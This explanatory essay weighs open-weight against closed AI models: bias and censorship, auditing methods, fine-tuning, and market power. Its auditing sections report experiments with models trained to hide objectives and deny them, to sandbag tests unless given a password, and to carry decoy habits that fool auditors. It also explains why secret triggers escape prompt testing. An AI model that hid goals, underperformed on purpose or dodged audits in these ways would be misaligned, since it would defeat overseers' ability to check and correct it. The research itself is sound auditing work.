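Regulation is a plausible cause. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu tested two other explanations. If Chinese training text were responsible, the models should have been far more open in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese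 and American models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have done badly on less sensitive topics, but the gap narrowed a lot on those topics. The ChatGLM version they tested, released before the rules took effect, refused least among the Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that their findings are observational and do not establish what caused the differences.

Censorship can affect models from other countries too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports some evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who didn't know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to portray a government more favourably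 in its own country's language if the press there was less free.

All of these findings about models' answers came from sending prompts and reading replies. Outsiders have found several leanings in closed models this way, so they don't need weights to find one that shows in ordinary conversation. Weights do let them learn more about where a leaning comes from. For example, an auditor who runs DeepSeek's weights without the company's filters or system prompts can see which refusals come from training.

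### What each kind of access allows

The table compares what an auditor can do with each kind of access. Each row assumes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Compare answers across wordings, languages and models | Rare behaviour, and behaviour with an unknown trigger |
| White-box access | Read and alter internal activity, control the exact input, retrain the model | Mechanisms the tools don't capture, and the source of an assumption |
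| Training data | Search for documents, count opinions, retrain with some documents removed | The combined effect of many documents, and data the developer left out |

Suppose a model does something objectionable in response to a fraction *p* of random prompts. The chance that an auditor sees it at least once in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the auditor wants a 95% chance, then

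n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, an auditor who wants to see a behaviour that occurs with probability *p* needs about three divided by *p* prompts. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand prompts, that is about 3,000 prompts, which costs very little. If it occurs once in a million, the auditor needs about three million, yet a service that handled a billion prompts a day would produce it about a thousand times daily.

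The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. An insult is easy to recognise, but an answer slightly worse than the model could have given is not. If the auditor notices only one case in five, they need about 15,000 prompts instead of 3,000. The test prompts also have to resemble the ones people send, or the behaviour may appear at quite a different rate.

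Random prompts are very unlikely to find a secret phrase that triggers hidden behaviour. A phrase of four words from a list of 10,000 has 10¹⁶ possible versions, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. This is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, says that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

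An auditor with white-box access to a model could, in principle, find a hidden behaviour without knowing the phrase that triggers it. One method is to train a probe, a simple program that looks for a chosen pattern in the model's internal activity, such as signs of deception. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of separate features, some of which people can name. The auditor can also steer the model by adding a pattern to its activity and watching how its answers change.

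An auditor who has the weights also has full control over the model's input. The auditor can write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These techniques don't require knowledge of the model's internals, but a commercial chat service may not allow them.

### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, is the most direct test of whether access matters. They trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The resulting model's hidden aim was to do whatever reward models would score highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

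Four teams who didn't know the aim tried to find it. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, much like a customer, and failed.

This is the result advocates of openness would hope for, but it comes from four teams and a single model. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. An ordinary open-weight release would have given outsiders only the weights. A company that had deliberately hidden an aim in its model would also be unlikely to publish the documents that revealed it.

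Later experiments suggest that access to weights alone helps less than that result implied. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder auditing game with partners in late 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which would deliberately do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform on purpose, but their makers had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

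The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models with prompts and probes, and they classified one of the five correctly. They cleared one of the cheating models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models as well, they got two right. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a cheating model's full performance, but it sometimes improved an honest model too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been cheating. The game was harder than many real audits would be, since a team was trying to fool the auditors. Ten models in two games are also too few for reliable success rates.

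In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours in one of four ways, and also trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests, scepticism about AI regulation, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

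The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. With the three most successful tools, the rate rose to between 52% and 58%, and none of these tools examined the model's internals. Each used a second AI system to write many varied inputs, then collected the model's output as it continued raw text, wrote the user's next message, or finished an answer that someone else had begun.

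Tools that examined a model's internals helped with some models and made results worse with others. Sparse autoencoders raised successes from one in 16 to eight in 16 for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, though two of the tools that only varied the input reached 15. A method meant to steer models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. None of the internal tools exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write users' messages did, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

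Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. The agent also had no training data to search, unlike the successful teams in the original experiment. This may explain much of the difference in results, although those teams were also human experts.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from another form of access. Its method fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters to bring out hidden behaviour. The method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested, which were smaller ones based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed the behaviour when prompted with the right trigger, so the result provides little evidence about fainter tendencies.

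So far, access to a model's weights has helped auditors at least as much by letting them retrain the model and feed it unusual inputs as by letting them read its internals. A developer could offer some of that retraining and testing through a fine-tuning service, without releasing the model.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

An auditor who wants to know why a model leans a certain way needs its training data, and a means of searching it.

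When a developer publishes all of a model's training data, outsiders can check whether phrases in the model's answers also appear there. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights these word-for-word matches in answers from the institute's OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). The institute sorted every position in the text alphabetically in advance, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matches, keeps the ones made of rarer words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

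In one example, an OLMo model generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found documents containing the same words, often with a link to the original web page. A user could then judge whether the page was trustworthy.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a document and a model's answer doesn't mean the document caused the answer. The tool also matches only wording, not ideas. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in computer code was enough to stop it from matching longer passages. Political assumptions are even harder to match. A model might learn from a million articles to treat economic growth as obviously good, without repeating a sentence from any of them.

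Counting is more useful than matching for that kind of assumption. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the published training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and used language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Every dataset they examined leaned left overall. In OLMo 3's main pretraining data, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. In the examples used for its first stage of post-training, the figures were 2.27% and 0.36%.

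They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides, using 72 versions of each statement and asking 30 times per version. The models' positions closely matched those in the data across eight policy issues, with a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed these positions after pretraining. This is evidence that a model's politics don't come only from raters or company policy. Nobody could have checked this so directly without the data.

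The sorting method caught 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had labelled, so the true imbalance may be larger than the study reports. A correlation also can't show that the documents caused the models' positions.

To test whether training data causes a bias, researchers have to change the data and train the model again. Waight and colleagues did this on a small scale by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Its answers in other languages also shifted, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

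Waight and colleagues needed three kinds of access to make their argument about commercial models. Open data showed that state media was in a typical training set, and open weights showed that such text can shift a model's answers. Black-box tests showed that closed models behave as if they had also been trained on state media, and that they can complete distinctive phrases from it 3–10% of the time. The claim that state media shaped the closed models is still an inference, because the companies haven't said what they trained on. Without the open data and weights, the researchers would have found a pattern in the answers but had very little evidence to explain it.

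### The limits of an audit

Auditors who have all of a large model's weights can still explain only small parts of what it does. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a model's computation explain why it produced one particular token, whereas an assumption about politics or family life may affect pages of text. An explanation can also be correct but leave out other parts of the model that produce the same behaviour. Even if auditors find the mechanism, they may not be able to change it.

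Finding bias is also difficult because nobody has a neutral model to compare with. Buyl and colleagues decline to say which of the 19 models they studied are biased, and cite philosophers who doubt that ideological neutrality is possible. Training a model on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents wouldn't settle whether it is neutral, because people in Sweden and Texas would put the centre in different places. It is hard to say even whether "Love" or "Freedom" is the more neutral answer to the question of what the greatest thing is.

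An auditor can still make useful comparisons by stating the standard, which might be another model, the same model in another language, the views of a particular population, or the facts. Facts make the strongest case where they are available. If a model's output identifies Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese nuclear scientist, people who disagree about Chinese politics can still agree that it is wrong.

Audits also need skilled people, who are scarce. The British game took 240 person-hours from specialists, and they still got most of the answers wrong. Tse and colleagues argue that releasing weights brings in a wider pool of evaluators, including regulators, civil society groups and academics. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, develops open-weight models and has an interest in making this argument. The claim is still reasonable, but these evaluators need the time, training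 and chips to do the work.

One careful audit of an open model can serve everyone who uses the same file, whereas an audit of a closed model may be out of date after the next update. In this respect, the shortage of experts matters less for open models.

### What a published specification can and cannot settle

Closed developers can reply that outsiders don't need to search for a model's values, because the companies publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how the models should behave. The companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and what they found.

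Documents that state how a model should behave give audits a standard they otherwise lack, a benefit that advocates of open weights sometimes overlook. If a company says its model should present both sides of a contested political question and the model presents only one, an outsider can call that a failure without having to define neutrality. When a developer releases weights without such a statement, nobody outside can tell whether a leaning was deliberate or accidental.

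A published specification records what the developer intended, but many of a model's assumptions are unintended. A developer is unlikely to have written down that its model should prefer freedom to love, or that it should describe a government more favorably when someone asks in that government's language. Readers also can't confirm that the specification is complete, that the developer trained the model to follow it, or that the service uses the published system prompt.

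System cards have a similar weakness, because the developer chooses the tests and decides which results to report. Anthropic's disclosure of the hidden restriction on Fable 5 shows how useful system cards can be and how much their usefulness depends on the company's candour.

Outsiders can check a closed model against its specification only by prompting it and reading its answers. They would find a common departure quickly, but they would need a few thousand prompts or more to find a rare one, and they would probably never find one triggered by a secret phrase. Companies can partly make up for this by giving selected evaluators deeper access, on terms the companies set. If the weights were downloadable and the specification published, anyone with the skill could compare the two without asking permission, although experiments so far suggest they might still miss a well-hidden behaviour.

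## Can outsiders change what a model assumes and values?

An outsider who finds an objectionable assumption in a model can usually change the answers that revealed it. Changing the assumption itself is harder, because a model can learn to answer one set of questions differently without changing its other behavior. The table lists the main methods, from least to most expensive.

| Method | What the outsider supplies | What it can change | Main weakness |
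|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, examples and documents with each request | Tone, format, role, and the facts the model has to hand | Nothing lasts beyond the conversation |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | Manner, refusals, skill at a particular task | The model may copy the examples without applying them more widely |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to grade the model's own answers | Which of its possible answers the model tends to give | A good answer has to turn up before anyone can reward it |
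| Continued pretraining | A large body of text | Command of a language or field, and general leanings | It takes many chips, and the model can forget what it knew |

Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it works on any model. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, within rules they set. Continued pretraining usually requires downloaded weights, preferably saved before the developer's post-training.

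### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. The training software has to store the weights, how each one should change, and a running record of its recent changes. This usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the add-on method that Nief and colleagues tested, avoids most of this. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

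W′ = W + BA

If W has n rows and n columns, then B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank. For an input x, the model now computes Wx + B(Ax). A condenses the n numbers in x into r numbers, and B expands them back to n. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the count is:

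Full fine-tuning: n² = 4,096² = 16,777,216 numbers

LoRA: 2nr = 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8%

In exchange for this saving, LoRA at rank 16 can change a matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can change the matrix in any way.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports experiments on when the restriction matters. The company's researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried many learning rates (the size of each adjustment) so that a bad setting would not disadvantage either method. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, but less efficiently when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. It also did worse with large batches, and when the researchers applied it only to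 the attention matrices, as many earlier practitioners had done.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The researchers had expected this because a grade carries very little information. They trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, the model has only about 320,000 bits to learn, while rank-1 LoRA adds about 3 million weights to an 8-billion-weight Llama model. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, LoRA needs about 67% of the computation that full fine-tuning does.

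These experiments measured prediction error and mathematics scores, so they provide little evidence on whether LoRA changes a model's values as thoroughly as full fine-tuning does. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. Nief and colleagues' finding that hidden preferences passed through LoRA but not through full fine-tuning also suggests that two models can do equally well on the training task and differ in other ways.

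### Training without a cluster

An outsider still needs enough chips to hold the frozen weights. Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025 to supply those chips. The customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying the data, the scoring rule and the order of the steps. Tinker runs the heavy computation on the company's clusters, using LoRA, and the customer can switch to a larger model by changing one line. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes this as replacing the work of hiring an infrastructure team, finding chips, setting up software and working out why runs fail. By December 2025, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, anyone could sign up and fine-tune Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights.

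Small training jobs are cheap. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. At that rate, three passes over 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $6.60. Huynh, who writes for a rival cloud company, adds that renting chips directly is two to four times cheaper for models this small. The finished addition to the model is a file of tens of megabytes, according to *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, a University of Virginia module that teaches students to use Tinker.

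Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the rough rule that the added matrices should contain at least as many numbers as the training answers contain tokens. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model at the default rank of 32, that allows about 88 million tokens, which is more than enough to teach the model a hospital's style of writing reports but far too few to teach it a new language.

Tinker supplies the chips and the engineering, but the customer still has to know what a good answer looks like and how to test for one. Models are starting to help with this too. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) ("Former OpenAI technology chief launches a model that lets users train AI themselves") describes a demonstration in which Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on its own. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected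 its mistakes. The job took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426, and the Qwen model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%.

### The argument from local knowledge

Thinking Machines also argues on philosophical grounds for training models in many places. Its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge and on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A chef developing a recipe has both kinds of knowledge, and it changes with each day's results. Thinking Machines argues that a more intelligent central model would not solve the problem, because that knowledge never reaches the centre. It concludes that people should train models where they work, and keep training them. The company makes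 an exception for chess and mathematics, where people can state the goal exactly and no relevant knowledge is hidden.

This is a stronger argument for local control of AI than for local fine-tuning.

A restaurant can put today's stock and bookings into a prompt, which is a better place than the weights for knowledge that will be out of date by evening. Polanyi's point is also a problem for fine-tuning, because a chef who can't put a skill into words can't write it into training examples. Grading avoids some of this problem, since the chef can often tell which of two recipes is better without being able to say why.

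The company's own results don't show whether outsiders can change what a model assumes and values. In one test, Inkling 2 Small took 75 training steps to reach a level of investment analysis that its predecessor had needed 200 steps to reach. But the data came from public earnings calls, which any central lab could have used.

### Small languages

Small languages are a better test, because much of the knowledge is hard to collect from outside the community. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Within ten days, about 2,500 volunteers had recorded about 310 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings and open-source software to train a speech-recognition model that was about 86% accurate. In 2024 Nvidia, whose tools Te Hiku had since adopted, reported 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech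 that mixed it with English.

That campaign depended on people's trust in the broadcaster, so a distant company would have struggled to run it. Te Hiku keeps the recordings under its own licence, which is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from them. But large labs can gather some local knowledge without the community's help. OpenAI trained its open speech model Whisper on web audio that included about 1,400 hours labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the speakers.

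Etxaniz and co-authors (2024), most of them at the University of the Basque Country, adapted Meta's downloadable Llama 2 to Basque. They made their model, Latxa, by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, about 0.2% of the amount Meta had used. Latxa clearly beat earlier open models in Basque. It was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in command of the language, but behind it in reading comprehension and general knowledge.

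In *BertaQA* (2024), the same group tested models on questions about Basque culture and on questions of wider interest. Continued pretraining in Basque made models much better at the cultural questions, even when the researchers asked them in English. This is good evidence that local text adds knowledge that a central model lacks. The training required a public supercomputer, so the method is available to a university with official backing but not to most community groups.

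### Do prompts leave deeper habits in place?

Thinking Machines argues that when users try to change a model's values with prompts, "surface properties change while the deeper habits remain". Developers also have a good reason to keep it that way, since anyone could attack a model whose core behaviour changed easily with a prompt. People who want a model with different values must therefore change its weights.

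*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some support for the claim about prompts. It asked dozens of models to name a fruit and got four different answers. When it asked for an unusual fruit, it got twelve, but 44% of the responses were durian and 34% were rambutan, so the models had moved from one stock answer to another.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues had more success with prompts in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They asked 15 models for metaphors and tried five rewordings, one of which told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Both studies concern originality, and a model's moral or political leanings may respond to prompts differently.

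Fine-tuning doesn't always change ingrained habits either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) taught a pretrained Llama model to follow instructions and added one unusual metaphor per topic to the training examples. One compared time to a sandwich. Asked for a metaphor about time, the trained model still compared it to a river 48% of the time, and it never picked up the food metaphors. When the added example used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones, although the model did learn the odd metaphor for time when the training examples included five to seven copies of it.

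Values can take far more data to shift. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma needed about 100,000 human comparisons before the gap between their preferences for achievement and relationships narrowed substantially. With a reward model built on Qwen, the gap remained even then. They conclude that a developer who chooses a base model is also choosing values. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports similar results for cognitive biases, errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. When the researchers swapped instruction data between models, each model's pattern of biases was still closer to those of models with the same pretraining than to those of models with the same instruction data.

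Other habits come mainly from post-training, and these may be easier for an outsider to undo. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined biases such as adopting an answer the user suggested. In four of five model families, the pretrained version showed these biases at most 4% as often as the finished one. Later training can also change a model's answers substantially. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that share a base, and their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories.

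The claim about weights is therefore partly right, because training can change more than prompting can. But an outsider with a few thousand examples will mostly be working with tendencies the base model already has. A closed developer's fine-tuning service also puts a customer's values into weights, so the advantage of training over prompting doesn't show that users must own the weights. Ownership matters because the developer can refuse to do the fine-tuning or later retire the model.

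### R1 1776

The best-known attempt to change a model's politics is R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. In a statement quoted by eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use DeepSeek-R1 "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". According to There's AI For That's directory entry *R1 1776*, which relays the company's figures, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, gathered about 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained R1 on answers that included the reasoning.

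Perplexity tested its modified model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, according to the model's fact sheet, *R1 1776*. Human reviewers and other language models judged how often it evaded the questions or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity reports that the new model answered freely and reasoned as well as the original. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* lists the ability tests, which covered general knowledge, reading and mathematics.

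The company designed both the training and the test, so its result needs outside confirmation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) provided some by examining a smaller version with 70 billion weights. At full precision, attempts to bring out censored answers failed. In a compressed copy, which stores each weight less exactly, some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back. The retraining may have suppressed the old behaviour without removing all of it.

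Perplexity's R1 1776 shows that an outsider can reverse a deliberate restriction without the developer's consent. It does not show that the model is "unbiased", which is how the fact sheet describes it. Testing whether a model answers a question about Taiwan can't establish that the answer is neutral, and Perplexity's own staff and reviewers decided what a good answer was. Few of the people affected by Chinese censorship have the money to retrain a model with 671 billion weights, as Perplexity did.

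### Do more developers mean more variety?

Thousands of groups adapting models to their own values may produce less variety than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models gave similar answers to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. They used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both described a phone case with the words "sleek, without compromising".

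Schaeffer and colleagues object that those numbers mean little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remained, because the original pairs were two to three times as likely to score above 0.8. A comparison with human answers was also missing, which matters because people compare time to a river too.

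Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied one. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. The average similarities were:

- 0.857 between two answers from the same model
- 0.750 between answers from different models
- 0.657 between answers from different people

Switching from one model to another recovered about half of the variety lost by relying on a single model. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The smallest models produced incoherent text in Basque, which probably explains some of the variety there.

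Parikh's survey avoids the problem of measuring meaning by asking for a single word. Across 105 models from more than twenty labs, 95% of answers to "Name a tree" were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older study of American students. Models were more concentrated than people in 18 of 20 categories. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given everyone else's:

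surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

Each extra point means an answer is half as common. Models from American frontier labs averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese labs 1.59, so the country made almost no difference. Six models that communities or small groups had tuned, often to give them a personality, averaged 2.50. But much of their variety came from random sampling, and that variety shrank when Parikh set the models to give their most likely answer.

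In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that current models' outputs are similar in content but different in wording. From 2024 to 2026, individual models became more repetitive, but models became less like one another on most of the measures that changed.

None of these studies focuses on contested values, where developers differ more. The American and Chinese models that Buyl and colleagues compared differed sharply on Hong Kong's opposition politicians, because of their makers' choices, their training data or both. Having more developers seems to add variety when their aims or data differ, and much less when they train on similar text with similar methods. A thousand fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model may differ in manner and specialist skill but still share most of the original model's assumptions.

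### Correcting a bias and inserting one

The method Perplexity used to make R1 discuss censored topics would work equally well to make another model avoid them. Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 documents to make a Llama model more favourable to the Chinese government. People can also change a model without meaning to. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports that fine-tuning several models on books changed the models' associations with religion and race in different directions. After training, Llama 3 70B mentioned Christianity and Islam less often, while Google's Gemini mentioned them more often.

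The starting model affects how much such training can change it. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined programs that judge the sentiment of Bengali text. A model pretrained specifically for Bengali was easier to change through fine-tuning than a general multilingual one. This helps a community that wants to correct the model, but also anyone who wants to distort it.

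The freedom to reshape a model this deeply also lets people strip out its safeguards. Thinking Machines acknowledges that people could use this freedom to do harm. It promises research on safer models that people can still own, but its essay doesn't explain how those models would work.

Open weights do give outsiders one way to detect an inserted bias. Christian and colleagues made a deliberately "authoritarian" version of a small Gemma model by training it to favour ten words associated with authority. They then tried to recover those words by comparing the altered model with the original. For each possible word, they calculated:

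score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered model. The score is high when a word has become much more likely and at least one of the models might plausibly produce it. The score recovered the ten words better than any other measure tested. To use it, an auditor must have the probabilities from both models, know which original the altered model came from, and ask a question whose answer the alteration affects.

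## Do open models shift power away from the largest companies?

When a community fine-tunes Qwen or Llama, Alibaba or Meta keeps a good deal of influence over the assumptions built into the resulting model. Economic power is a separate matter, because a hospital with no say in how a developer trained a model can still gain a lot from being able to buy that model from another supplier.

### The competition argument

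A customer who dislikes the price or terms of a closed model usually has to change models, which means testing a new one and often rewriting the prompts. If the weights are public, several companies can host and sell the same model, so the customer can switch suppliers without changing models. The hosted versions aren't always identical, because some hosts compress the weights or make mistakes in their serving software. But the hosts compete mainly on price and speed, which should push the price down towards the cost of running the chips.

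Open models may also hold down the price of closed ones. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, borrows loosely from the economic theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist will price competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. Suppose the best open model costs p(open), and the closed model's extra ability is worth v to a customer. The most the closed developer can charge that customer is

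p(closed) = p(open) + v

In July, Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's Fable at $50 per million output tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at $15. If a job takes the same number of tokens on both models, Fable is the better buy only for customers who value its extra ability at $35 or more per million tokens. Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which push drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and look for profit in new ones.

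According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Open models aren't the only cause, since chips and software also improved and closed developers were competing with one another.

Customers have also moved toward open models. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a service that passes developers' requests on to various models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the text passing through it in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Services like this attract developers who compare and switch models, so these figures probably overstate the shift. The 56% figure and Menlo's estimate that three closed developers held 88% of the market could both be right, because Menlo measured spending by American companies nine months earlier.

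Mozilla puts open models at roughly a third of use and 4% of revenue. If those two figures describe the same market, the average price of open models relative to closed ones is

(0.04 ÷ 0.33) / (0.96 ÷ 0.67) ≈ 0.08

or about a twelfth. That fits Alderson's observation that hosts generally charge less than a tenth of what the frontier labs do. Customers have gained a great deal, but the closed developers still collect nearly all the money, and money buys the next round of chips. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion in August. Moonshot's had passed $200 million by July, according to its financial adviser.

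Moonshot wants a larger share, and its licence for K3 gives it a basis to ask for one. The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, says Moonshot sought up to 30% of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, without reaching an agreement. A host that spends c on each million tokens and pays Moonshot a share s of its revenue must charge at least c/(1 − s) to break even. At 30%, that is 1.43c, or 43% more than without the fee. Competition among hosts can't remove this extra cost if they all owe Moonshot the same share. The competition argument is therefore much stronger for a model like GLM-5.2, which anyone can sell under the MIT licence, than for K3.

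### The owners of everything else

The best-known objection to the economic case is that a competitor needs more than a model. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend the more open systems. But they argue that even complete openness does not by itself produce meaningful competition, because a few large companies would still control the chips, cloud services, data, paid labour behind the data and main development tools.

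Tools are the least obvious item on that list. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, give the example of PyTorch, free software that Meta created and most researchers use to build models. In their view, the owner of such a tool can shape the designs, working methods and tests that everyone else uses by default. The owner also benefits when outsiders improve software that its products rely on, and when new graduates already know how to use it. The example is weaker now because Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation with several corporate members in 2022, though most of those members are also large technology companies.

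Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, draw on precedents from older software. Android is open source, but the phone market is still concentrated and Google retains considerable control over it. Firefox gave people another browser and pushed its competitors to improve, but most people use one of a few others. They concluded that an open alternative limits what the leading companies can do but doesn't necessarily create a market of many equals. They expected AI companies to build businesses around open models, and thought those businesses might also become concentrated.

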